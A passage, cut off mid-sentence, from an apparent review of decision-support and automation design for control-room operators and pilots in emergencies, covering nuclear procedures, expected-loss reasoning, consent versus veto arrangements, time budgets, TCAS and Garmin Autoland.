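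Explanations raised trust, but the tool's accuracy had no significant effect on it. If that pattern is real, a supplier could win operators' trust by improving the explanations without fixing the errors, and a trust questionnaire would be a poor way to choose between two tools. The researchers expected explanations to make operators more likely to follow recommendations, which is an improvement only when the recommendations are right.

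However, the result does not prove that people cannot tell how accurate a tool is. With about ten people in each group, a comparison between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. Each participant also used the tool at only one level of accuracy, so they had no better or worse version to compare it with. Participants' confidence in their own answers did vary with the tool's accuracy, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong even if they did not blame the tool.

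By contrast, *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a study with physicians, found that both diagnostic accuracy and trust were significantly higher with a more reliable AI system. When the system was unreliable, physicians took longer with some formats of explanation, perhaps because they were checking its advice. Their medical knowledge may have made the errors easier to spot. For an operator who cannot easily see errors, the display could include the tool's record on similar faults, such as "correct in 31 of 40 tests", so that the operator can base trust on more than the quality of the explanation.

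### Explanations when the tool is unsure

Dutta, Josan and colleagues' next experiment, reported in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (2026), compared two kinds of explanation. Basic explanations gave the likelihood of each cause in words, while advanced ones gave it in numbers and added a detailed justification. Each participant had one session with each kind, and both sessions included cases where Daphne's diagnosis was fairly certain and cases where it was not.

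High uncertainty significantly worsened results across the measures, including task performance, trust, reliance, satisfaction and confidence. Lower trust and reliance are not necessarily bad, since people should depend less on an uncertain diagnosis. Advanced explanations improved performance most when uncertainty was high. The abstract again gives no effect sizes.

The advanced version changed two things at once, so the experiment cannot show whether the numbers or the justifications helped. There was also no session without an explanation. The result does support matching the amount of detail to the difficulty of the case. The screen could show a short reason when one cause is much more likely than the others, and automatically open the full comparison when two are close, so that a busy operator does not have to ask for it.

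Such a display would depend on the tool's own estimate of its uncertainty, so a novel fault that a classifier labels with 99% confidence would get the shortest explanation. The warning about unfamiliar readings should therefore also open the details, regardless of the confidence figure.

### Making automation visible to licensed crews

Most of the evidence from trained operators comes from research on *automation transparency*, the principle that operators should be able to see what automatic systems are doing and why. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators, which reproduce a whole plant and its control room.

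The first two experiments concerned automation attached to individual components, including controllers, protection systems and interlocks (which block an action unless certain conditions hold). If an interlock keeps a valve shut and the display does not show the interlock, an operator may waste time looking for a fault in the valve. Making such automation visible appeared to improve the crews' performance.

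In the third experiment, software carried out whole procedures itself, and separate displays showed the crews what it was doing. Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the same benefits, and they advise caution in applying the principle to software that acts as an agent.

The null result does not show that visibility was useless or harmful, because the third experiment differed from the others in both the kind of automation and the way the displays presented it. Software that executes a procedure also makes a series of decisions, so its displays must convey much more than the state of one interlock. A diagnostic assistant leaves the controls to the crew, as the component displays did, but like the procedure software, it reasons about the whole plant, so its makers cannot assume that the favourable results apply to it.

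*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, found that transparency tended to be beneficial. Results varied with the task, the type of software and how closely designers had integrated the extra information into the main displays. The level of integration might help explain the result of the third nuclear experiment, which put the information on separate displays, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the other differences.

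The Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, a popular design model, has weaker support. Under it, software shows its goals, then its reasoning, then the outcome it predicts. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) examined the tests of this model, all of which used military decision aids.

| Outcome | What the tests found |
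|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes improved as predicted, sometimes not |
| Workload | Mostly weak or non-significant effects; one test found large effects on some aspects only |
| Trust | Convincing in some tests, limited to parts of the data in others |
| Situation awareness | Small effects in one test, none in another; three others did not report it |

Teams had also put different information at the same level of the model, sometimes within one laboratory. A buyer who reads that a display follows SAT still has to ask what the display shows and whether anyone has tested that version with operators.

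Skraaning and colleagues also note that "transparency" has the opposite meaning in other fields, where it describes technology that works so smoothly that users do not notice it. They place the 737 MAX's MCAS in this category. Emails between its developers and the regulator showed that the developers intended it to work without pilots noticing. That approach may suit automation that fails safely, but when MCAS received a false sensor reading, the pilots had to deal with the actions of a system they could not see.

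### Commenting on the operator's own diagnosis

In *critiquing*, the operator proposes a diagnosis and the tool looks for problems with it, which reverses the usual order. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, defines a critic as a program that takes a description of the problem and the user's partial or final solution, and returns comments. Such a program can be useful even when its knowledge is limited, because it can spot a contradiction without being able to solve the whole problem. It also suits people who are unwilling to hand over the decision.

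For example, suppose a reactor operator enters "steam line break". The tool could point out that radiation is rising on the steam side of one steam generator, which a ruptured tube would explain but a broken steam line alone would not. The operator then knows which reading to recheck and what it might mean. If the diagnosis fits the evidence, the tool does not need to interrupt.

*Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1999) evaluated the idea in blood banking. Before a transfusion, medical technologists have to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that could attack the donated cells. They test the blood against a panel of known cells and rule out antibodies one by one. The team's program, AIDA, checked the technologists' reasoning as they worked, so it could catch a wrong elimination before it led to a wrong conclusion.

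An earlier account of the system, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues' *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (1995), compares technologists who used AIDA with a control group that had no decision support. The AIDA group made significantly fewer misdiagnoses across the four test cases (p < 0.000005), but the p-value does not show how many errors the program prevented. A comparison with unaided technologists also cannot show whether critiquing works better than displaying an answer.

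If a critiquing tool has no information about a fault, it will flag no problem with the operator's diagnosis, and the operator may take this as agreement. The tool should therefore distinguish "no conflict found" from "unable to check this diagnosis". Critiquing also offers little to an operator who has no idea what is wrong, since there is no diagnosis to comment on.

The biggest drawback of critiquing in an emergency is the time it takes. The operator has to form a diagnosis, enter it, read the criticism and perhaps start again, and still needs time to act. If forming the diagnosis takes four minutes, entering it and reading the criticism take half a minute each, starting again takes two minutes and the recovery takes three, the operator needs ten minutes. Critiquing would suit a slow loss of cooling that leaves an hour to respond, but not a fault that will shut the plant down in six minutes.

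Designers could save some of that time by inferring the diagnosis from what the operator does. The procedure an operator opens usually indicates what they think has happened, so software could immediately check its entry conditions and highlight any that do not hold. Cho and Lee's interface already compares entry conditions with plant readings for the tool's own candidates. Running the same check on the operator's choice would add a form of critiquing without requiring extra typing, though a wrong objection could delay a correct response.

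## Choosing and carrying out the recovery

Once operators have a diagnosis, or have run out of time to look for one, they must choose a response. In *cause-based recovery*, they identify the fault and follow the procedure for it. In *function-based recovery*, they restore whatever the system needs to stay safe, such as cooling, pressure or power, without first finding the cause. If the level in a cooling-water tank is falling, for example, operators could find the leaking pipe and isolate it, or pump in more water and look for the leak afterwards. Isolating the pipe causes less disruption but works only if they pick the right one.

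### Why nuclear procedures changed after 1979

Before the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plants organised their emergency procedures by cause. Workers had to diagnose an accident before they knew which steps to take (Lochbaum, 2016, *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*). Even a correct diagnosis did not help much if the equipment named in the procedure was unavailable or broken.

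The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists other weaknesses of cause-based procedures in its guidance on operating procedures. Operators may face an event that nobody analysed in advance. Most of these procedures assume that an accident will develop in a particular way. They also have no links to one another, which leaves operators without a planned method for two events at once, such as a broken steam line during a loss of coolant.

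In December 1982, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required each plant to submit a package for upgrading its emergency procedures, and began auditing the results in 1984, according to its *Inspection Procedure for Upgraded Emergency Operating Procedures*. The upgraded procedures start from a short, ranked list of *critical safety functions*. For a pressurised-water reactor, these typically include stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators and keeping the containment building intact. Operators check the readings for each function and deal first with the most important one under threat. The IAEA prefers this approach because operators can choose good actions without diagnosing the accident. In Britain, EDF Energy describes similar "state oriented" emergency procedures for the EPR reactor.

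A support tool that works this way can help with a novel fault. Even if it can't name the fault, it can show which function is failing, how much time is left and which working equipment could restore the function. It needs trustworthy readings and an up-to-date list of available equipment to do this, which are much easier to provide than a complete list of possible faults.

A weakness of function-based recovery is that it can miss actions that depend on the cause of the accident. Wood-Leaver and Associates' *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, written after the accident, warns that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, leading to an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. For instance, reactor pressure falls both when a pipe breaks inside the containment building and when a steam generator tube ruptures. Adding water helps in both cases,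 but after a tube rupture the operators must also isolate the damaged steam generator, or radioactive coolant will keep leaking into the steam system. Many plants therefore use both approaches, and the crew monitors the safety functions while diagnosing the cause.

The IAEA also calls for a detailed analysis of heat and fluid flow to show that the standard actions for each function can withstand the most severe threat to it. A tool that generates its own function-based actions would need the same analysis. Any recovery also needs working equipment. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami knocked out both AC and DC power, and operators lost most of their means of controlling the plant.

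### Finding and following the procedure

The simplest way for software to select a procedure is to compare each procedure's entry conditions with the current readings, as Cho and Lee's display does. Each condition should evaluate to true, false or unknown. Suppose a tube has ruptured, and the procedure for it requires radiation in the steam line and falling pressure. If the radiation monitor has failed, a tool that counts a missing reading as false would discard the right procedure.

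*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) summarises tests of two rule-based tools for nuclear plants. In an experiment with 32 graduate students, a tool for identifying the right abnormal procedure reduced errors and decision time by 25% each. The other tool, for the first stage of an emergency, cut the number of operator tasks by 95% in scenario tests. Fewer tasks should save time, but this result does not show whether operators would make better decisions.

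After the operator selects a procedure, software can help them keep their place in it. The IAEA's *Human Factors Engineering in the Design of Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers three types of computerised procedure.

| Type | What it adds to the written steps |
|---|---|
| I | Nothing beyond a screen version of the paper procedure, with manual step tracking |
| II | Live plant readings, and an automatic record of progress |
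| III | Controls for operating equipment from the same screen, and sometimes automatic sequences |

The IAEA allows Type II and III systems to suggest a procedure but leaves the choice to the operator. It recommends that the system alert the operator when the plant's condition calls for entering, leaving or changing a procedure. The system should also show the data and rules behind its results, and indicate whether it is still monitoring a condition. An operator who doesn't know that monitoring has stopped could wait for an alert that the system will not give.

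Computerised procedures can fail during an emergency, so the crew also need paper copies in the same format. To switch to paper safely, they have to know which procedures were in progress, which steps they had completed and which conditions the software was monitoring. The software should therefore store this information somewhere it will survive a software failure.

A single written step can also require several actions. "Normalise system X" may require an operator to open three screens and press five buttons. In *AutoGraph*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a map of a reactor simulator's screens that records each control's name, position and screen. Their software matches a written step to a path through this map, flags steps that need several actions, and can click through the path itself.

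They tested it with six graduate students on five tasks and report large time savings. They point out that such a map covers how to operate the interface, but that working out why to act and what the effect will be requires a model of the plant. The software could therefore carry out the wrong procedure quickly and without a mistake in any step. Because the map stores screen positions, engineers would also have to update it whenever the layout changed.

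### Predicting what an action will do

A fast simulation can start from the plant's current state and calculate the result of each possible action before the operator chooses one. For example, in the formaldehyde plant described earlier, a pump draws liquid from a tank, and nitrogen fills the space to keep the pressure up. In this example, the main nitrogen supply has failed, and the backup takes two minutes to start. In the model described in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, damage is certain below 96,800 pascals. Suppose the pressure is 99,000 pascals and falling by 1,500 a minute, and that slowing the pump would reduce the fall to 700 a minute.

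| Action | Pressure after two minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 96,000 | Crosses the limit after about 1.5 minutes |
| Start the backup supply | 96,000 | Crosses the limit before the backup starts |
| Slow the pump | 97,600 | Crosses the limit after about 3 minutes |
| Do both | 97,600 | Backup starts in time |

Starting the backup supply alone would be too late in this case, even though it is the obvious response to a failed supply. The formaldehyde team suggest adding a "what if" display to show operators such comparisons.

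These predictions are reliable only if the diagnosis is correct. If the tank also has an undiagnosed leak, the pressure will fall faster than the simulation shows. When two causes remain plausible, the tool should simulate each action under both and highlight any actions that work in both cases.

### When the likeliest cause points to the wrong action

A tool also has to account for how bad each outcome would be. In the earlier ammonia example, a clean air test left a 4% chance of a real leak and an 82% chance of an instrument error. A tool that considered only the likeliest cause would send the crew back into the module. A better method calculates the *expected loss* of each action:

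expected loss = Σ P(cause | evidence) × loss(action, cause)

In this illustration, staying isolated results in a loss of 1 unit whatever the cause. Entering results in a loss of 1,000 units if there is a leak and no loss if there isn't.

| Action | Loss if there is a leak (4%) | Loss if there is no leak (96%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the module | 1,000 | 0 | 40 |
| Stay isolated | 1 | 1 | 1 |

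The best action may not be the one that suits the most likely cause. Here, an instrument error is about twenty times as likely as a leak, but the expected loss from not isolating is 40 times the expected loss from isolating.

The figure of 1,000 is a value judgement that people should make and write down before an emergency. Its exact size doesn't affect the decision in this case, because isolation remains the better choice as long as entering during a leak is more than 25 times as bad as staying out.

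The same calculation shows when to return. At 1,000 to 1, entering becomes the better choice once the probability of a leak falls below 0.1%. With the test figures used earlier, a second independent clean test would lower that probability to just under 0.5%, and a third to about 0.05%.

Waiting also does harm, and the harm can grow. The crew in 2015 lost cooling and power while the ammonia loop was idle, so a realistic tool would increase the penalty for isolation over time. It should also compare more options than "enter" and "stay out". That crew chose a third option and went back in wearing masks, which made a wrong diagnosis less dangerous.

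### How the formaldehyde-plant tool makes a recommendation

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues built this kind of calculation into their tool for the formaldehyde plant. It uses an *influence diagram*, a Bayesian network with extra nodes for the operator's possible actions and the cost of each outcome. It also uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* describes what happens when the automatic nitrogen control fails and the tank pressure drops:

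1. The conflict measure described earlier shows that the nitrogen flow is too low for automatic mode, and that a control failure would explain it.
2. The influence diagram takes the fault and the current readings and forecasts the tank's condition over the next ten minutes, in one-minute steps, for each action.
3. It multiplies the probability of each accident by its cost, which is about $1 million for a tank explosion, and selects the action with the best result. Here, that is to switch to manual control and set the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour.
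4. A reinforcement-learning program proposes an exact setting, 5.6. The tool uses this number only if it falls within the diagram's range.
5. The operator sees the fault, its possible consequences and the recommended steps, and carries them out.

The diagram recommends a range because it divides every quantity into intervals. Narrower intervals would give more precise advice, but the probability tables would become too large to calculate in time. The team filled many of the tables from the plant's physical equations, trying 25 values within each interval.

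The learning program's score, or *reward*, is the total distance between the readings and their targets, with a minus sign:

reward = −Σ |reading − target|

Abbas and colleagues activate the program only in abnormal conditions, so it has less to learn. The reward does not include the cost of an explosion, which makes the check against the diagram's range an important safeguard. But if the diagnosis is wrong, the range may be wrong too, and the check will not reveal the error.

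It is also unclear how much the learning program adds. In the example, its answer of 5.6 is almost the same as the midpoint of the range, 5.5. The team's experiment, mostly with students, compared people with and without the whole tool, so it cannot separate the program's effect from the diagram's.

The ten-minute forecast is also limited because it assumes the operator will make the right decision at every later step. A slow or mistaken operator could have less time than the forecast suggests. The tool covers only the nitrogen tank and one cooling problem, because the team considered it infeasible to model the whole plant for this work.

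### Carrying out the actions and checking that they worked

Conditions can change between a recommendation and the action, so the operator or the software should check the preconditions again just before each step. Before switching to a backup nitrogen supply, for example, someone should confirm that the backup has enough pressure. The IAEA recommends displaying warnings so that operators read them before they act. If software carries out a sequence, it should stop at built-in hold points and wait for approval. Operators can add hold points but should not be able to remove the built-in ones.

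When there is time, operators should take reversible steps first. An operator can speed up a slowed pump again but cannot put back a chemical after venting it. Designers should judge reversibility by the effect on the whole plant, since closing a valve that can be reopened in seconds may still mean days of work to restore the plant. On the space station, reversing the ammonia shutdown took four days. Making one change at a time also helps the operator tell which action caused the response. In the tank example, there is no time to make changes separately, so the operator has to slow the pump and start the backup together.

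Operators then need evidence that the action worked. For a valve that should open to restore pressure, each of these signs confirms more than the one before it:

| Sign | What it confirms | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Command sent | The control system issued the order | Whether the valve moved |
| Position sensor shows "open" | The valve moved, if the sensor works | Whether anything is flowing |
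| Downstream meter shows flow | Gas or liquid is getting through | Whether the flow is sufficient |
| Pressure recovers | The function is returning | Whether it will last |

The confirming measurement should come from a sensor that does not share a power supply or data unit with the one that raised the alarm. Otherwise, a single fault could produce both a false alarm and a false recovery.

Before each recovery action, the tool should show which reading should change, by how much and how soon. If the expected change does not appear, the operator should first check whether the action took place. If it did, the diagnosis may be wrong, and repeating the action could waste the remaining time.

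When the main nitrogen supply fails, the formaldehyde tool first diagnoses a fault in the automatic control and recommends manual operation. It checks again ten seconds later, and because the flow is still low, it changes the diagnosis to a failed supply and recommends the backup. Ten seconds may be enough for a gas flow to respond, but the temperature of a large vessel could take many minutes, so each action needs its own waiting time.

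In another scenario, the cooling-water flow stays abnormal after the operator tries manual control. The tool then recommends calling the supervisor, who sends a field operator to repair the fault. Meanwhile, the tool helps the control-room operator keep the reactor temperature within limits. This division of work is sensible when a fault can't be repaired from the control room.

The IAEA recommends that software be able to stop an automatic sequence when a necessary condition is not met, then show why the sequence stopped, which steps are complete and which remain. The operator can then continue by hand.

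A recovery is complete only when the system stays safe without temporary measures. After the backup nitrogen has restored the pressure, the formaldehyde tool recommends returning the pump to automatic control. The operator should still watch the pressure, since the backup supply may be too weak to maintain it once the pump is no longer slowed.

### How the response made Three Mile Island worse

The President's Commission found that mechanical malfunctions started the accident at Three Mile Island and that human errors in the response made it much worse. The operators cut back the emergency cooling flow because the water level in the pressurizer was high, while coolant was escaping through a stuck relief valve.

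The pressurizer level was misleading. As the reactor lost coolant and pressure, some of the remaining water boiled, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer. Cutting the emergency flow left less water in the reactor, so more of it boiled. This helped keep the level high, which seemed to justify the mistaken cut.

A tool that estimated the amount of coolant from that level alone would have recommended the same mistake, even if it followed a function-based procedure. The low pressure was a better clue, because overfilling should have raised the pressure along with the level. Operators can also compare the coolant's temperature with its boiling point at the current pressure. The difference, called the *subcooling margin*, shows how close the coolant is to boiling.

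More than two hours passed before someone closed a second valve on the same line and stopped the leak. Closing it earlier would have been a quick, reversible way to test the operators' belief that the relief valve was shut. If they had been right, closing the second valve would have changed little. Because the relief valve was open, the pressure would have started to recover, giving the operators good evidence of where the coolant was going.

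## Deciding who acts when time is short

At Three Mile Island, closing one valve at any time in the first two hours would have helped. Other faults leave a minute or two to act. For those, designers have to decide beforehand which steps a person will take, which software will take, and what happens if the person is late.

### Degree of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Software can take over each function separately, partly or completely. The table shows how this might look in a plant where the pressure in a tank is falling.

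| Function | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A screen shows every reading | Software picks out the readings that matter |
| Analysing it | A trend line shows where the pressure is heading | Software names the cause |
| Deciding | Software lists possible actions | Software chooses one |
| Acting | The operator works each control | Software runs the whole sequence |

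The *degree of automation* is how much of this work the machine does. It rises when software does more of one function or also takes on a later one. This gives only a rough order, because if one tool diagnoses every fault but recommends nothing, and another diagnoses little but chooses actions, neither clearly has the higher degree.

Parasuraman and his co-authors judge a design first by how it affects the operator, including their workload, situation awareness and skill. They then consider how reliable the software is and the consequences of a wrong action.

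### Four working arrangements

For decisions and actions, most tools use one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The operator, who also acts | Nothing happens |
| Action on consent | The operator, and software then acts | Nothing happens |
| Action unless vetoed | Software, unless the operator stops it | Software acts when the veto window closes |
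| Automatic action, reported afterwards | Software | Software has already acted |

A tool can have more authority over some actions than others. The NASA Ames prototype, for instance, needs the crew's consent for most changes to the vehicle but not for safing.

Consent and veto look similar on a screen, and they give the same result when the operator answers in time. They differ when the operator is busy, confused or slow. Suppose the software's chosen action is right with probability p. If the operator stays silent, a veto arrangement carries out the wrong action in a share 1 − p of cases, while a consent arrangement misses the right action in a share p. The veto arrangement has the lower expected loss when

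loss from a wrong action / loss from a missed action < p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9. Starting an unneeded backup pump does little harm, so a veto is suitable for that action. Venting a toxic gas by mistake could be far more than nine times as bad as waiting, so that action should need consent. p should be estimated from the kinds of cases in which operators don't respond, because those are probably harder than average for both the software and the operator.

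### Fitting the steps into the time margin

A *time budget* shows whether an arrangement can work. For example, a fault might push a plant past its limit in 180 seconds. The operator needs 20 seconds to notice the alert, 30 to read the tool's diagnosis, 60 to check it against other instruments, 20 to decide and 30 to act. The plant then takes 40 seconds to respond. The total is 200 seconds, 20 more than are available.

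| Option | Time needed | Time margin | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator does everything | 200 s | 180 s | −20 s |
| The operator skips the check | 140 s | 180 s | 40 s |
| Software acts in 2 s once the operator consents | 172 s | 180 s | 8 s |
| Safing comes first and adds 120 s | 200 s | 300 s | 100 s |

Skipping the check saves more time than any other change to the operator's own steps, but it removes the operator's only chance to find out that the tool is wrong. Without the check, the operator only delays the action and signs off on it. If a designer accepts that nobody will check the diagnosis, software could act at once and bring the plant under control in 42 seconds, and the designer should then get the software approved as an automatic system.

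Automating the action keeps the check but leaves only eight seconds. If the figures are averages, and each of the operator's steps varies independently with a standard deviation of a third of its average, the operator would run out of time in more than a third of events. Safing leaves enough time for a slow operator, but designers also have to consider its drawbacks, as the false ammonia alarm showed.

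A designer can build such a budget as follows:

1. Estimate the time margin for the fastest credible version of the fault.
2. Time each step with trained operators in a simulator, and use the slow times rather than the average.
3. Add the time the tool itself needs. A classifier that needs several minutes of readings, like Aseeri's, would be useless here.
4. Add the plant's response time, because the limit applies to the plant and not to the moment someone presses a button.
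5. If the total is too long, first shorten the steps that need no judgement, such as noticing the alert and operating the controls. Then look for a safing action that buys time. If neither is enough, automate the response.

The time left can also determine who acts during an event. Software could ask for consent while the operator has enough time to respond, and act on its own once there is too little. This keeps the operator involved when time allows, but the operator has to know at every moment which rule applies. Otherwise, the operator may be startled when a valve closes without a request for consent, or may wait for the software to act while it is waiting for an answer. The display should therefore show who will act next and how long remains until that changes.

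### When a veto is consent in name only

In the same example, suppose the software announces what it will do and gives the operator 30 seconds to stop it. The operator needs 130 seconds to notice, read, check and decide. When the 30 seconds run out, the operator has spent ten seconds reading and has checked nothing, so any decision to stop the software in that time is a guess.

A 130-second window would just fit, since the software's action and the plant's response take another 42 seconds. But if 130 seconds is an average, about half of events would need longer. Where the veto window is shorter than a slow operator's checking time, the record should describe the action as automatic. Otherwise an investigation may treat the operator's silence as approval and blame them for a decision they may not have had time to make.

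A short window for intervening can still be useful when the checking has already been done. For example, a maintenance supervisor who knows that a test is under way can stop an unnecessary shutdown in five seconds.

### How long nuclear operators get

Nuclear regulators set some of the rules for who acts in an accident before a plant is built. A designer showing that a reactor would survive an accident can count on an operator's action only if the operator has enough time to take it. German safety rules have long required automatic systems to control an accident for the first 30 minutes without help from the crew. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation likewise expects automatic protection against faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes.

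The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approach is closer to the time budget above. Where a plant relies on manual action to back up a digital protection system, the commission compares the time available with the time operators need, and looks more closely when the difference is under 30 minutes.

These rules restrict what designers may assume and do not stop operators from acting sooner. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the automatic emergency cooling within about five minutes. A support tool that gives a diagnosis in the first half hour may encourage early action, which helps if the diagnosis is right. If a plant's automatic systems can cope for 30 minutes, operators risk little by using some of that time to check the diagnosis.

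### Collision avoidance in fighters and airliners

A fighter pilot who blacks out in a hard turn, or who is concentrating on a target, may have a few seconds before hitting the ground. The US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system continuously predicts the path a recovery would follow and compares it with a stored terrain map. When a recovery is about to become impossible, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

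The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" the pilot above avoiding a collision. The system therefore waits until after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with intentional low flying. Pilots can override it, but it does not need their consent to act, because an unconscious pilot could not give it. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

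Airliners have slightly more time. Their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. On most aircraft the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves and should begin it within about five seconds of the instruction.

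TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, nominally only gives advice, but the five seconds pilots have to respond are too short to work out whether the advice is sound. In July 2002, two aircraft converged over Überlingen in Germany. One crew followed TCAS and descended. A controller had told the other crew to descend as well, and they continued to do so after TCAS told them to climb. The collision killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Aviation authorities have since clarified that pilots must follow the TCAS instruction even when it contradicts the controller's. The rule and the certified software now determine the manoeuvre, and the pilot carries it out. On some newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can also fly it.

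### The first emergency use of Autoland

The avionics company Garmin makes Autoland, a system that takes over a small aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) explains that a passenger can start it with a button, or it starts by itself when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It chooses an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, radios air traffic control and lands.

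The first reported emergency use of Garmin's Emergency Autoland was on 20 December 2025, and both pilots were conscious. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the emergency systems engaged automatically because of the cabin pressure. The aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, landed, braked and shut down its engines.

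The pilots faced cloud, icing, mountains and an unexplained loss of pressure. They could have taken over, but the company says they chose to leave the system engaged, monitor it and stay ready to fly by hand. In effect, a system built to act without a pilot became one that acts unless a pilot overrides it. One of its broadcasts gave 19 minutes to landing, which left the pilots enough time to decide whether to override it.

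That broadcast also falsely announced "pilot incapacitation". The software had no data on the pilots' condition beyond the trigger that had started it. Another pilot heard someone in an oxygen mask make a couple of calls about lost pressure, but the tower treated the aircraft as one with no radio. According to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the Federal Aviation Administration also said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the message presented an assumption as a fact, whereas "Emergency autoland active, pilot condition unknown" would have been accurate.

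Buffalo River Aviation gave the system's "all-or-nothing" design as one reason for leaving it on. A design that let pilots take back the radio while the system kept flying might have suited them better, but a frightened passenger could misuse the extra controls.

*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still listed only one real activation ten months later. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%, so trust in the system has to rest almost entirely on its certification tests.

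### What makes a problem narrow enough to automate

None of these systems diagnoses a fault. Autoland did not need to identify why the cabin lost pressure, because landing was a good response whatever the cause.

| System | What triggers it | Possible responses | Cost of an unnecessary response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter ground-collision avoidance | Predicted path meets the terrain map | Roll upright and pull up | A spoiled manoeuvre |
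| TCAS | Another aircraft's height and closing speed | Climb, descend or limit either | A brief change of height |
| Autoland | A button, an inactive pilot or low cabin pressure | Fly to a suitable runway and land | A diversion and a closed airport |
| Automatic reactor shutdown | A measured limit | Insert the control rods | Lost power and a restart |

In each case a few measurements define the danger, one kind of response suits almost every cause, and an unnecessary response usually does little harm. Engineers can also test the response thoroughly in advance, and it is easy to tell when it has finished. The collision-avoidance deadlines also leave a person almost no time to do better.

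The ammonia alarm of 2015 only partly fits this description. Isolating the crew was a good response to either a leak or a false alarm, but restarting the cooling loop depended on knowing which of the two had happened. Designers can apply the same distinction elsewhere by automating the first protective step and leaving the steps that depend on the cause to people with more time.

### Advice under time pressure

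People might rely more on a tool when time is short, which would help if the tool were better than they are. Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey tested this in two laboratory experiments published in 2022. Participants looked for dangerous items in X-ray images of luggage, with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. They worked either alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one.

When people received the aid's advice before inspecting the image, time pressure lowered their performance as much as it did for people working alone. When the advice came after their own inspection, time pressure lowered the performance only of people without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment by pushing people towards the better source, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

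The result is further reason to ask operators for a first impression before showing them the tool's answer. But a luggage image contains all the evidence at once, whereas a reactor's readings keep changing and operators can look for more evidence.

In a 2024 study using logic puzzles, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI assistance were most useful. They also found that people who tended to follow wrong advice used the assistance differently from people who did not. A display tested only with unhurried users may therefore be unsuitable for an emergency. The study did not include trained crews handling a real plant.

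### Does more automation make failures worse?

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. More automation helped while it worked but did more harm when it failed. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later paper by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, compares this finding to felling trees, since taller trees fall harder.

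They used *Kendall's tau*, which compares two rankings. It is +1 when an outcome always rises with the degree of automation, −1 when it always falls, and 0 when it has no overall tendency to rise or fall.

| Outcome | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

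The harm seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this move, tau was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. This is plausible because people who choose actions themselves have to keep track of what is going on. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both. Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large it is, so −0.90 does not necessarily mean a large drop in performance. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

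*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), one of the 18 studies, complicates any simple rule about where to stop automating. People gained most when software carried out the actions, but they recovered less well when that software failed. Results were worse when people and software generated options together than when either did so alone, so that arrangement needs testing like any other design, even though it may seem a sensible compromise.

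Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with professional operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Crews used computerised procedures to test a plant's pressure-relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close. The crews with more automation handled the failure no worse and had better situation awareness on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the earlier model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

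Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

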